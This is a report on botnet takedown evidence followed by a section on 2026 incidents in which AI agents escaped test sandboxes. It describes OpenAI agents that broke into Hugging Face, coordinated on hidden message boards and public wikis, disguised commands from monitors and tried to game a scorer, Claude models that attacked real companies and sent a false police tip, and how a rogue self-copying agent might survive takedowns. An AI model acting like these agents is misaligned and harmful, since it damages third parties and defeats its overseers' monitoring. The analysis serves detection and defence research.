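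*Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption* reports that all or nearly all of the active machines were soon communicating only with that server. Spreading control across many computers had made the botnet harder to take down, but each machine still had to find others, and defenders could interfere with that process. The same action disabled CryptoLocker, ransomware that GameOver Zeus had been installing. CryptoLocker could not reach its servers, so it could no longer encrypt newly infected computers.

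The operators had also protected their most important commands with digital signatures, so defenders without the signing key could cut the machines off but probably could not order them to uninstall the malware.

A botnet can survive the loss of nearly all its servers, as TrickBot did. In October 2020, Microsoft obtained a US court order against TrickBot's servers and reported disabling 94% of them within two weeks, but the operators still had a few working and soon added more. The share of servers seized is therefore a poor measure of success. Similarly, blocking 249 of Conficker's 250 daily domain names would have achieved almost nothing.

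### Cleaning the machines

After a takedown, infected machines disappear from a sinkhole's records as their owners clean or replace them. Asghari and colleagues used these records to track Conficker in 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014. Conficker was an unusually good case for measuring cleanup because its operators had abandoned it and Microsoft had released its patch long before.

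Infected computers were hard to count by IP address. German internet providers typically gave customers a new address every day, while Dutch customers could keep one for months, so one infected German computer could look like seven in a week. The team avoided most of this problem by counting the addresses active in each hour. This missed computers that were switched off, but it allowed a fair comparison of how fast the numbers fell.

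After Conficker infections peaked, they fell by 37% a year in the median country. The rate ranged from about 23% in the slowest countries to more than 50% in the fastest. In many countries, Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it infected, so people with infected computers seem to have replaced them later than others did.

Six of the countries had national centres that helped internet providers warn infected customers and offered those customers cleaning tools. Asghari and colleagues found no clear difference between these countries and the others in how fast infections grew, how high they peaked or how quickly they fell. Participants in Germany and the Netherlands said they had passed Conficker data to the providers, who may have ignored it because the botnet no longer seemed dangerous.

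A machine still infected with Conficker after years without updates was also open to other malware. About 15% of the IP addresses in a GameOver Zeus sinkhole in late 2014 also appeared in Conficker's. Shared and changing addresses may inflate this figure, but a stricter day-by-day comparison still found a 6% overlap.

Software piracy and general technical development explained most of the differences in how badly Conficker hit each country. People with pirated copies of Windows often turned off automatic updates for fear of losing access. All else equal, countries with high piracy rates had an infection peak about 5.5 times as high as those with low rates. Asghari and colleagues therefore consider automatic updates and automatic malware removal some of the best tools, since they work even for owners who ignore warnings.

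#### Quarantining customers

A provider can get a customer's attention by cutting off most of their internet access. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a European provider that had several million customers. The test covered households infected with Mirai, malware that hijacks cameras, routers and similar devices.

The provider could place a customer in a "walled garden", which allowed access to only 41 websites, including banks, webmail and security tools. Customers who tried to visit any other site saw a page explaining the infection. They could release themselves by filling in a form saying what they had done about the infection, but those quarantined repeatedly within 30 days lost this option.

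Çetin and colleagues randomly assigned 40 infected customers to quarantine, 40 to an email with the same advice and 43 to a control group that heard nothing for 14 days. They counted a customer as clean only if no infection reappeared in the following three weeks. The table compares these results with those for the two older botnets. The halving time for GameOver Zeus assumes that the decline continued at the same rate.

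| Infection and response | Infections gone | Time for half to go |
|---|---|---|
| Conficker, median country after the peak | 37% in a year | About 18 months |
| GameOver Zeus, after the takedown | 31% in about six weeks | About 11 weeks |
| Mirai, no warning | 74% in 14 days | 66 hours |
| Mirai, email only | 77% in 14 days | 74 hours |
| Mirai, quarantine | 92% in 14 days | 26 hours |

Quarantine worked, but the email made no measurable difference. The size of the benefit is quite uncertain because the groups were small. The 92% and 74% figures correspond to about three customers still infected in one group and 11 in the other.

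The figure for customers who heard nothing is high partly because Mirai sits only in a device's working memory, so switching the device off removes it. More than a third of the infections in the control group disappeared within an hour. Business customers also received no warnings but recovered more slowly, presumably because they restart their equipment less often. Half of their infections lasted more than eight days.

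As with Code Red, a restarted device is still vulnerable, and in the laboratory devices were reinfected with Mirai within minutes. Yet only five of 97 customers from an earlier stage of the study were reinfected over the next five months, even though some of these customers had mistakenly tried to clean an infected device by running antivirus software on a separate computer. Çetin and colleagues found no satisfactory explanation for the low reinfection rate.

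In the earlier illustration, a replicator on household devices shrinks only if the average copy survives for less than 4.3 days. Conficker infections lasted about two years on average after the peak, roughly 180 times that limit. Quarantine removed most Mirai infections fast enough, but if the 8% it missed lasted 60 days, those alone would raise the average above the limit. Malware that survived a restart would presumably take longer to clean.

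A provider can quarantine only the infections it knows about. Çetin and colleagues monitored a large block of unused addresses and detected about 150 infected addresses a day in the provider's network. The reports the provider acted on contained only about a tenth as many. The number of infected customers fell to fewer than 80 a day by the end of the study, but the study could not determine how much of that decline came from the quarantines.

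Cost is another obstacle, because the provider pays for the quarantine system and for support calls from annoyed customers, while most of the benefit goes to people on other networks. Noroozian's *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware* describes quarantining as effective but costly and hard to expand. There is no obvious substitute for the providers' help, since more than 87% of the addresses infected with Mirai belonged to home broadband networks.

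#### Removing malware remotely

Police did not need owners' cooperation to act against Emotet and Qakbot on infected computers. After taking over Emotet's servers in January 2021, they sent infected computers an update that deleted the malware on 25 April. The delay gave companies time to look for other malware that Emotet had installed. In August 2023, the FBI redirected Qakbot's traffic to its own servers and used them to instruct infected computers to download an uninstaller.

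This is much faster than waiting for people to respond to emails, but it removes only the malware that police target. Anything that Emotet or Qakbot had already installed stayed on the computer, and the original route into it might still be open.

Emotet and Qakbot both returned after the takedowns. In November 2021, researchers saw computers infected with TrickBot installing a new version of Emotet, so the failure to shut down TrickBot had helped Emotet return. Qakbot appeared in new phishing emails in December 2023. In both cases, police had cleaned the infected machines, but people who still had the malware could infect new ones.

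### Deterring the operators

The best evidence on deterrence comes from "booters", websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, often for around $20 a month. Many work without a botnet, by sending small requests to badly configured servers that then flood the victim with much larger replies. But after a seizure, their operators must decide whether to start again, just as a botnet's operators must, and researchers can easily see whether they do.

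On 14 December 2022, the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 of the largest booters. Authorities also charged six people in the United States and arrested an 18-year-old in Britain. In May 2023, they seized another 13 domains, belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had lost domains in December. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) tracks what happened to the services, their customers and the number of attacks.

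Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 23 never returned. The other 25 came back under new domains after a median of 19 hours. All 11 in the second wave returned, half of them within 42 hours. The median time operators took to set up a new domain after buying it fell from eight hours to two. The less committed operators had probably left after the first seizure.

The seized booter sites received 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day before the first wave. When the booters returned, their replacement sites settled at about 5,000. But attacks recovered within about six weeks, so customers must have found other services or methods. The two booters that reported more than half of all attacks survived both waves, and small new ones appeared.

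Vu and colleagues estimate that the first wave reduced attacks worldwide by 20% to 40%. They used four datasets, including two networks of decoy servers and the booters' own published totals. After allowing for season and long-term trends, they estimate that the wave reduced the attacks recorded in each dataset by between 13% and 43%, excluding a type of attack that booters use less. The second wave had no clear effect in any of the four datasets.

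Even the first estimate may overstate the seizures' effect, because the police acted just before Christmas. In two of the four datasets, the models show almost the same unexplained drop around Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their result as an upper limit on the effect.

Police also tried to discourage customers. Britain's National Crime Agency set up fake booter sites that warned visitors about the law. The sites received about 7,000 visits in two months, but interest faded after roughly a week. An earlier campaign seems to have worked better. In 2017 and 2018, the agency spent a few thousand pounds on search adverts telling people in Britain that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while those on other countries kept rising, but the effect ended soon after the adverts stopped.

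These customers were often teenagers who thought they were doing nothing illegal, so they could learn something new from a warning. Vu and colleagues also found more talk of arrest on a popular hacking forum than five years earlier. Professional criminals already know they are breaking the law, so a warning is less likely to change their minds.

The research group's blog post *Taking Down Booters* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2025) argues that turning booters from an easy tool for teenagers into a niche service for committed criminals would be a success. This is a reasonable goal for police, who want to reduce total crime, but it would do little for the victims of those committed criminals.

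#### Repeated pressure on the suppliers

Since 2024, police in Europe and North America have run Operation Endgame, which repeatedly puts pressure on the more serious criminals who sell access to infected computers. The table shows its main phases.

| Phase | Main targets | Servers | Domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | SmokeLoader, IcedID and others | Over 100 | Over 2,000 |
| May 2025 | Qakbot, TrickBot, DanaBot and four others | About 300 | About 650 |
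| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | Over 1,025 | 20 |
| June 2026 | SocGholish, Amadey, StealC | 326 | 142 |
| November 2026 | CastleRAT, Gootloader, StealC | 235 | 257 |

Police arrested four suspects in the opening phase of Operation Endgame (Fortune, 2024). They then obtained the names of people who had bought access to infected machines from a seized database. ITPro's *Seized database helps Europol snare botnet customers in ‘Operation Endgame’ follow-up sting* describes the action against those customers. A takedown may therefore deter buyers, who now know that police can obtain a criminal supplier's records.

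The May 2025 phase of Operation Endgame targeted new malware variants and successor groups that had emerged since the 2024 takedowns (Securing Industry, *Operation ENDGAME cracks down on ransomware*). Qakbot and TrickBot were among the malware affected, years after the main actions against them (Riehle, *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware*, 2025). Authorities also obtained arrest warrants for 20 people (Eurojust, *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants*, 2025). DanaBot had resurfaced by November (TechRadar, *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs*).

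StealC is the clearest recent case of a target that needed a second takedown. Police and companies acted against it in June 2026 and took down another 102 of its servers in November, according to *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026). The June action did not shut StealC down. Its operators may have replaced the servers they lost, or investigators may have missed some.

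Europol announced no arrests in the November phase, according to VPNLab.io's *Europol takes down Gootloader, CastleRAT and StealC* (2026). Operators who remain free and keep their software and customers need only new servers, which are cheap. In the Conficker case, it took until 2011 for police to arrest members of a group that had made $72 million from fake antivirus software. Microsoft's $250,000 reward for information leading to the worm's creator apparently remained unpaid after seven years, according to Cluley's *Seven years on, the Conficker worm is not dead… but dominating*.

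Repeated action still costs criminals money and makes their services less reliable, so Operation Endgame may have prevented many attacks even though some targets returned. Nobody has yet published a study of it comparable to the one on booters. A good study would track ransomware attacks or the price of access to infected computers before and after each phase. The number of seized servers doesn't measure how many attacks were prevented, because it can also rise when criminal groups quickly replace their servers and police seize the replacements.

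### What the published record leaves out

Police choose which botnets to attack and which results to announce. They are unlikely to publicize an investigation that failed, or one they abandoned because the servers were in an uncooperative country. The well-known cases therefore probably make disrupting a botnet look easier than it is.

Follow-up reports may have the opposite bias, because a botnet's return attracts more attention than its slow decline. Asghari and colleagues could study Conficker for six years because it had survived so long. Because of these two biases, the share of famous takedowns that lasted is not a good estimate of how often takedowns work.

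Takedown announcements also come too early to include any recovery by the botnet. The Justice Department's update on GameOver Zeus is unusual in giving a figure for infected machines weeks after the action. The department described its measures as successful, which was fair as far as control of the botnet was concerned, but 69% of the infections remained.

Agencies may also describe the same action with different numbers. For the June 2026 phase of Operation Endgame, the headline of Fadilpašić (2026) is *27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered*, while the Dutch police's *Operation Endgame* gives more than 20 million logins and over a hundred servers and domains. The Shadowserver Foundation's *StealC Historical Bot Infection Special Report* counts 326 servers and 142 domains. These figures could all be correct if each organisation counted a different part of the operation,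 but a reader cannot combine them.

The number of stolen logins is an especially poor measure of a botnet's size, because one computer may hold dozens of passwords and criminals keep old ones long after the owner has cleaned the machine. It indicates how many accounts need new passwords. Security Affairs' *Europol Disrupts StealC and Amadey Malware Infrastructure in Operation Endgame* gives a more useful figure from Microsoft, which linked StealC and Amadey to more than 140,000 infected computers in the first two weeks of May. The same count for the weeks after the takedown would show how much difference it made.

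Counts of internet addresses can overstate the number of infected machines. Conficker's sinkhole recorded 223 million addresses in 2009, but Dark Reading's *Conficker Dead -- Long Live Conficker* put the number of infected machines at well over 6 million the following spring. Before the GameOver Zeus takedown, researchers had estimated 500,000 to one million infected computers, according to the law firm Hunton. After it, the sinkhole recorded nearly 1.9 million addresses over six weeks in late 2014. The increase may come entirely from changing addresses, so it doesn't show that the botnet grew.

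The booter study avoids several of these problems. Vu and colleagues followed every seized service, including those that disappeared, and used records from organisations with different interests. Some of the researchers had also helped the police choose targets, so they had more reason to report a lasting success than a six-week dip.

Botnets are harder to study this way. A sinkhole normally starts counting infected machines only when defenders redirect traffic to it, so any estimate of the botnet's earlier size usually comes from a source that counts differently. Çetin and colleagues avoided this problem by tracking Mirai through its attempts to spread, which they could observe before and after each quarantine but not while a customer was cut off. This method works only for malware that scans the internet widely enough to reach the unused addresses the researchers monitored.

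## Who noticed when AI agents got loose in 2026?

In the most serious incident disclosed in 2026, the victim noticed first. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, detected an intrusion by AI agents and cut off their access about two and a half days after they got in. OpenAI took another week to realise that the agents were its own. In most other known cases, the people whose systems the agents reached either noticed nothing or dealt with what looked like spam, and it took months for anyone to publicly trace the activity to an AI company.

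These agents were not fully rogue, because an AI company or its testing partner could switch off the computers they ran on. But they took unauthorised actions on other people's systems, so the incidents are the best evidence so far of which defences would detect an unexpected agent.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a very persistent model meant only for internal research. It used ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a weakness in software. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and some may be impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat.

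The agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They then took over a badly secured program run by another company's customer and used it as a base. They also collected login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. On 11 July, the agents got into Hugging Face's own systems. Less than 13 hours after first running commands there, they had administrator-level access to several groups of its servers.

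The recovered logs contain about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to Hugging Face's summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of these actions failed. Much of the activity on the first two days took place outside Hugging Face. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that the company later corrected its wording to say that the campaign lasted about four and a half days, but only two and a half inside its systems; the shorter period is the fairer test of its defences.

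Hugging Face found the intrusion with help from AI. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), language models sort the company's security alerts to separate real signals from noise, and connecting several of these signals revealed the break-in. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's later and longer timeline, adds that several security systems produced alerts during the attack but gave them too low a priority, and that nothing combined them at the time. The two accounts are compatible if the signals were connected only late in the attack.

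The busiest day was Saturday 11 July, with 7,677 actions, or 44% of the total. Hugging Face has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

The agents' control traffic was also hard to recognise. They left instructions and collected results through ordinary web services, including text-sharing sites and public datasets on Hugging Face itself, instead of setting up a command-and-control server. As noze points out, alarms based on domain reputation don't catch this traffic, because these domains have excellent reputations. Hugging Face also could not easily block its own datasets. The agents encrypted much of what they sent, so a simple search of the logs found only about a quarter of the stolen secrets that the team eventually recovered.

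Hugging Face reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days by having AI agents read the logs. It first tried commercial models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's, but their safeguards blocked much of the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that also did well in Anthropic's household-device tests, and ran it on its own hardware. A victim without the hardware or staff to do this would probably have taken longer.

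Two and a half days is fast compared with the ten-day median that Mandiant reports for detecting an intrusion. It is also an upper limit on detection time, since it includes Hugging Face's response time. In the earlier illustrations, removing copies this quickly would shrink a population on household devices, but not one that doubled every 53 minutes.

### OpenAI had earlier warnings

When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it knew that an AI agent system was responsible but not which model was involved or whose it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data there. OpenAI's report dates this contact to 17 July, but *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates it to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August.

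Accounts also differ on when OpenAI discovered its role. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, gives 19 July. OpenAI received an alert that day about unusual account activity inside its own research systems, but says that nothing at the time pointed to Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because the intruder had taken them. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that the agents used for storage.

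Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. The company and OpenAI worked out who was responsible only by comparing their findings, and OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

But OpenAI had noticed its agents misbehaving long before this. During training in May, agents had begun leaving notes for one another in the package service. OpenAI's report lists several occasions when staff or monitoring tools detected signs of trouble.

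| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The report mentions no shutdown |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents probing the research network | Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | The package service had crashed under the agents' activity, and monitoring raised an alert | Took the service offline, cancelled credentials and fixed the known flaws; tests resumed on 7 July |
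| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual account activity | Began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. That is fair for the attack on Hugging Face itself, which no alert at OpenAI revealed while it was happening. In late June and early July, however, the alarms worked but the response was inadequate. The responders on 27 June identified the right test and the message board, but OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not recognise the board's existence or importance when they dealt with the outage a week later.

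The delay between the alert and the first shutdowns on 19 July also gave the agents time to read hundreds of stored credentials and take control of more of OpenAI's research systems. In a separate run that day, agents using a different model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access.

OpenAI then disabled 311 storage areas used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models, but on 29 July they found another version still running. OpenAI needed more than a week to find every copy in use, even though it owned the computers, had the logs and knew which models it was looking for. Defenders would have none of these advantages against an agent spread across strangers' machines.

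OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning, and says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI tested the system on an incident whose outcome it already knew, and an earlier alert helps only if someone acts on it. The company now expects staff to pause a test if they cannot rule out a serious problem within 30 minutes, a rule that might have changed the outcome on 27 June.

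#### What outside investigators learned from the transcripts

OpenAI also let three outside researchers examine the agents' messages and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the tests joined the message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

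Hugging Face had inferred that the intruder was after the test's answers, which was reasonable because the agents did take files containing test solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. A victim can see only what an intruder does, without the written account of its reasons that the developer may have.

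In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had successfully disguised some of their commands. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its monitors see. Both statements can be true if a log accurately records a command that does something other than what it appears to do. A monitor that relied on the command's appearance could still be misled.

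It's also unclear how much Hugging Face's response did to end the attack. The last recovered action, on 13 July, came after its team had cut off network access. But early on 12 July, many of the agents had already stopped when two large batches of test runs ended for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish. A rogue agent would not be stopped this way, because it would not be running in a test session.

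### Messages on a public wiki

A separate group of OpenAI's agents was allowed to look things up on the web but not to post. They found that they could edit some old wikis and used them to share answers to timed research tasks. On 24 May, they started posting on DSEWiki, a little-used German site for software developers. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) puts the total at 18,000 messages under 3,700 names over six weeks.

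A human moderator noticed the posts on 2 June, nine days after they began, and started deleting them as spam. The agents still made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, or roughly 77 an hour. They responded to the deletions by making backup copies of pages. Posting stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst in early July. Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down, but the training run might just have ended, so OpenAI may not have known about the wiki.

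The moderator reacted reasonably to what looked like an ordinary nuisance. Some of the messages apparently identified their authors as OpenAI agents, but someone clearing thousands of junk edits has little reason to study them. The connection to OpenAI became public only on 4 September, 94 days after the moderator first noticed the messages. Four outside researchers, who were looking for traces of AI agents after the Hugging Face attack, found and published them.

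Willison quotes a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI officials had learned of the wiki weeks earlier and that some colleagues, including legal advisers, resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's public statement called the episode misalignment, meaning that the agents had failed to follow human intentions, but did not say when the company had learned of it. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that the company said the industry has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour and promised a framework for disclosing it.

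Researchers soon reported that the agents had reached more sites. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes a chemistry wiki run by a high-school teacher, which the agents edited nearly 30 times between May and July, and text-sharing sites where they exchanged more than 100 messages. The agents also used other people's exposed access keys to get public crime statistics from an FBI website. The researchers said this got around the site's restrictions on bots but did not expose private data.

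At Vanderbilt University, a public statistics page showed that the agents had requested one campus news address tens of thousands of times. The requests included the agents' crime-data queries and someone's access key. Vanderbilt's system had recorded everything needed to spot the problem, but an outside researcher seems to have been the first to recognise what the requests were. A rate limit might have reduced the number of requests, but it would not have identified who was making them.

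Volunteers had linked likely agent activity to at least 14 sites by 10 September. By then, the original researchers had added ten sites to their own report, but OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki, according to Axios. The two lists probably overlap, so their totals can't be added. OpenAI did not directly answer questions about how many sites its agents had used, according to a news story carried by Euronext. Without the company's records, outsiders can find only the agents that left recognisable text in public.

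Agents running on another company's model have behaved similarly. The law firm Steptoe describes tests at the UK's AI Security Institute in which separate agent runs, most of them using Anthropic's Mythos 5, turned a public code repository into a similar message board. A defender watching for a single agent behaving oddly could miss this cooperation, because each message may look harmless by itself.

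### What Anthropic found in its old transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had escaped notice in the same way. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 test runs, and by the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. One involved Mythos 5's malicious package on PyPI, whose automatic checks removed it within about an hour. The other two break-ins were more direct.

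In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs, the model attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. It identified the company as real but continued. In the other incident, an internal research model could not reach its intended target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the system as real.

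That attack ended only because the research model stopped on its own, which may have been luck. According to Anthropic's assessment of 9 September, the model usually continued when researchers reran the session from earlier points. An agent's own restraint is therefore not a reliable defence.

Anthropic tried to inform the three affected organisations on 27 July but could reach only two, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic had also missed the incidents until it looked for them, and then it found them in a day. According to a letter from members of Congress, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, the earliest incident took place in April and went undetected for about three months.

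These victims did much worse than Hugging Face, perhaps because they had weaker security. The models got in with basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords. But the attacks were also much quieter, since each involved a single agent instead of hundreds acting together. With so few cases, we can't tell how much each factor mattered. A lone rogue agent that broke into small companies would resemble the Anthropic cases more closely, so its victims would probably take longer to notice than the two and a half days Hugging Face took.

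#### The incident that the first search missed

The AI agents that Anthropic used to search for relevant transcripts missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these runs in August while collecting material for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems and was due to investigate independently. The runs included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried and failed to abandon its task, then broke into outside systems. No one had noticed this incident for about seven months.

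Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The four incidents consisted of seven runs, or about one in every 69 million transcripts searched. The first scan flagged about 1.3 million transcripts for each of those seven. Most flags correctly identified internet use, which is legitimate for many agents, but there were too many for people to read. Websites have the same problem with rare rogue sessions. Anthropic could manage it because it had complete transcripts and an AI model to read them, and did not have to decide within seconds whether to block anyone.

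AI reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated claims that it was in a simulation misled the monitor too. Monitors that check actions as they happen caught these behaviours reliably. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that blocks an attempt to escape a test environment before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. As with OpenAI's new monitoring, a stronger test will be whether it catches an incident that its designers did not already know about.

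#### A police tip marked as spam

On 9 October, Anthropic reported further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

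The best-known case was in July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, which may have kept detectives from wasting time on it. But it took two months for anyone to detect what had happened and report it to the police, who called the delay "unacceptable", according to news reports.

The spam label and the wiki moderator's deletions were ordinary anti-abuse measures that worked roughly as intended, but neither led anyone to ask where the material came from. Websites receive too much junk to practically investigate each piece, and nothing in a single false tip suggests that it came from an AI company's tests. The agent's developer could have connected the tip to its tests much sooner, because it had a record of the model filling in the form.

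### How a rogue agent might differ

All of these agents were working on tasks a company had given them, and Anthropic and OpenAI report no case in which one copied its weights to outside computers. Each agent therefore left a transcript or other logs with someone who could search them. An agent that copied its weights to hijacked machines and ran there would leave no such records, so even a late discovery like those Anthropic made in its transcripts might never happen.

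The agents also made only limited efforts to hide from people. Anthropic says that Claude never tried to conceal evidence in its four incidents, and OpenAI found little sign that its agents were trying to mislead human reviewers. Volunteers found the agents through the odd names and repeated phrases they used in public. The agents at Hugging Face encrypted their traffic and cleaned up after themselves, but made thousands of failed attempts. An agent trying to survive, or one that a criminal had launched, would have more reason to avoid notice.

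In the hacking tests, the models ran without the safeguards developers add to public products. OpenAI estimates that its usual product instructions and software can make such a model more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside its task. The incidents are therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary customers' agents misbehave. They are more useful for judging how well rogue agents can be detected, since an agent running on open weights would probably lack these safeguards too.

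The greatest uncertainty is about cases that nobody has found or disclosed, because a company that has not searched its transcripts cannot know whether it has any. Anthropic started looking for its incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure, and OpenAI acknowledged the wiki only after outsiders had found it. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Many of these involved no outside website, so the number is not a count of escapes.

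The table groups the incidents described here by who or what first detected a problem. In several cases, the first person or system to detect it did not identify an AI agent as the cause. None of the published accounts credits a CAPTCHA, a rate limit or a bot management service with raising the alarm.

| Who noticed first | What the agents did | Time taken | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's security team | Broke into its systems | At most about two and a half days | Hugging Face cut off access; many test runs had already ended |
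| An internal team at OpenAI | Exchanged messages and later attacked OpenAI's research systems | About two weeks to notice the message board, then eight more to stop the tests | OpenAI shut down the tests and models |
| PyPI's automatic checks | Published a malicious package | About one hour | PyPI removed the package, but the agent continued until its session timed out |
| A volunteer wiki's moderator | Posted thousands of messages | Nine days to notice, three more months for the public link to OpenAI | Posting stopped, perhaps because OpenAI ended the run |
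| Outside researchers | Left messages and made requests on other websites | About two to four months | Most known activity had already stopped |
| Anthropic, searching old transcripts | Broke into other organisations' systems | About three months for the earliest case in the first search, seven for the one it missed | One model stopped by itself; the other sessions ended |
| A spam check, then Anthropic | Sent a false tip to the police | Two months to detect and report | It was a single message |

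## Would a takedown work on AI agents that nobody controls?

A takedown could probably stop agents that depend on a hosted model, because the company running the model can cut off every copy it recognises. It would work much less well on agents that run on their own copy of the model's weights, since defenders would have to find and clean each machine. Nobody has yet reported a takedown of self-copying AI agents that had no operator. The evidence comes from agents that copied themselves in laboratory tests, criminals who use AI to run botnets, and a worm that spread through a software registry.

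### Which takedown steps carry over

Most botnet takedowns separate infected machines from the people who give them orders. An agent that makes its own decisions would carry on regardless.

| Step | Worm that a person launched | API-dependent replicator | Weight-carrying replicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace how copies communicate | Possible if they report back | The model's host has logs | Copies may not communicate |
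| Seize servers and domains | Stops new orders, but not copying | Removes only copies on those servers | Removes only copies on those servers |
| Cut off a service that all copies need | Depends on the worm's design | The host cancels their accounts | There may be no such service |
| Remove the software remotely | Possible if it accepts updates | No obvious channel | No obvious channel |
| Arrest the operator | Possible, but copies carry on | Nobody to arrest | Nobody to arrest |

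A sinkhole works because infected machines keep contacting a domain that defenders can take over. Weight-carrying copies might not contact any server. If they do exchange messages, they may use sites that defenders can't reasonably seize, just as the agents that attacked Hugging Face used its public datasets. For an API-dependent replicator, the model's host is better placed than a sinkhole operator, because it receives the full text of every request and the copies can't work out their next step if it stops answering.

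Police removed Emotet and Qakbot from infected computers by sending instructions through the botnets' own control channels, but a replicator that takes no orders has no such channel. Defenders might try planting text that tells it to stop, since a few visitors to Palisade's decoys followed planted instructions. But nobody has shown that this would make a replicator delete itself.

Arresting whoever launched a worm would not stop copies that need no orders. Conficker kept spreading after its operators had lost control of most of it. A rogue agent has no operator to arrest or deter, but also none to restart it after a takedown. Emotet came back after a takedown because people still had the software and a reason to use it. If defenders removed every copy of a rogue agent and fixed whatever had let the first one escape, the outbreak would probably be over.

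Removing almost every copy is much less useful than removing all of them. If a takedown removes a share f of the copies and the rest then spread freely, the population returns to its old size after log₂(1/(1 − f)) doublings. The table lists the recovery times for the two doubling times used earlier.

| Share of copies removed | Recovery on household devices (3-day doubling) | Recovery in Palisade's projection (53-minute doubling) |
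|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 days | 53 minutes |
| 90% | 10 days | 2.9 hours |
| 99% | 20 days | 5.9 hours |
| 99.9% | 30 days | 8.8 hours |

These figures assume that vulnerable machines remain plentiful and that nobody removes the surviving copies. Patching the flaw the agents used would slow their return, although the Toronto worm could look for another. Even so, removing 99% of the copies once would gain defenders less than three weeks in the household case. They would have to keep removing copies, which police and companies have rarely managed with botnets.

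### A botnet that fits on four pages

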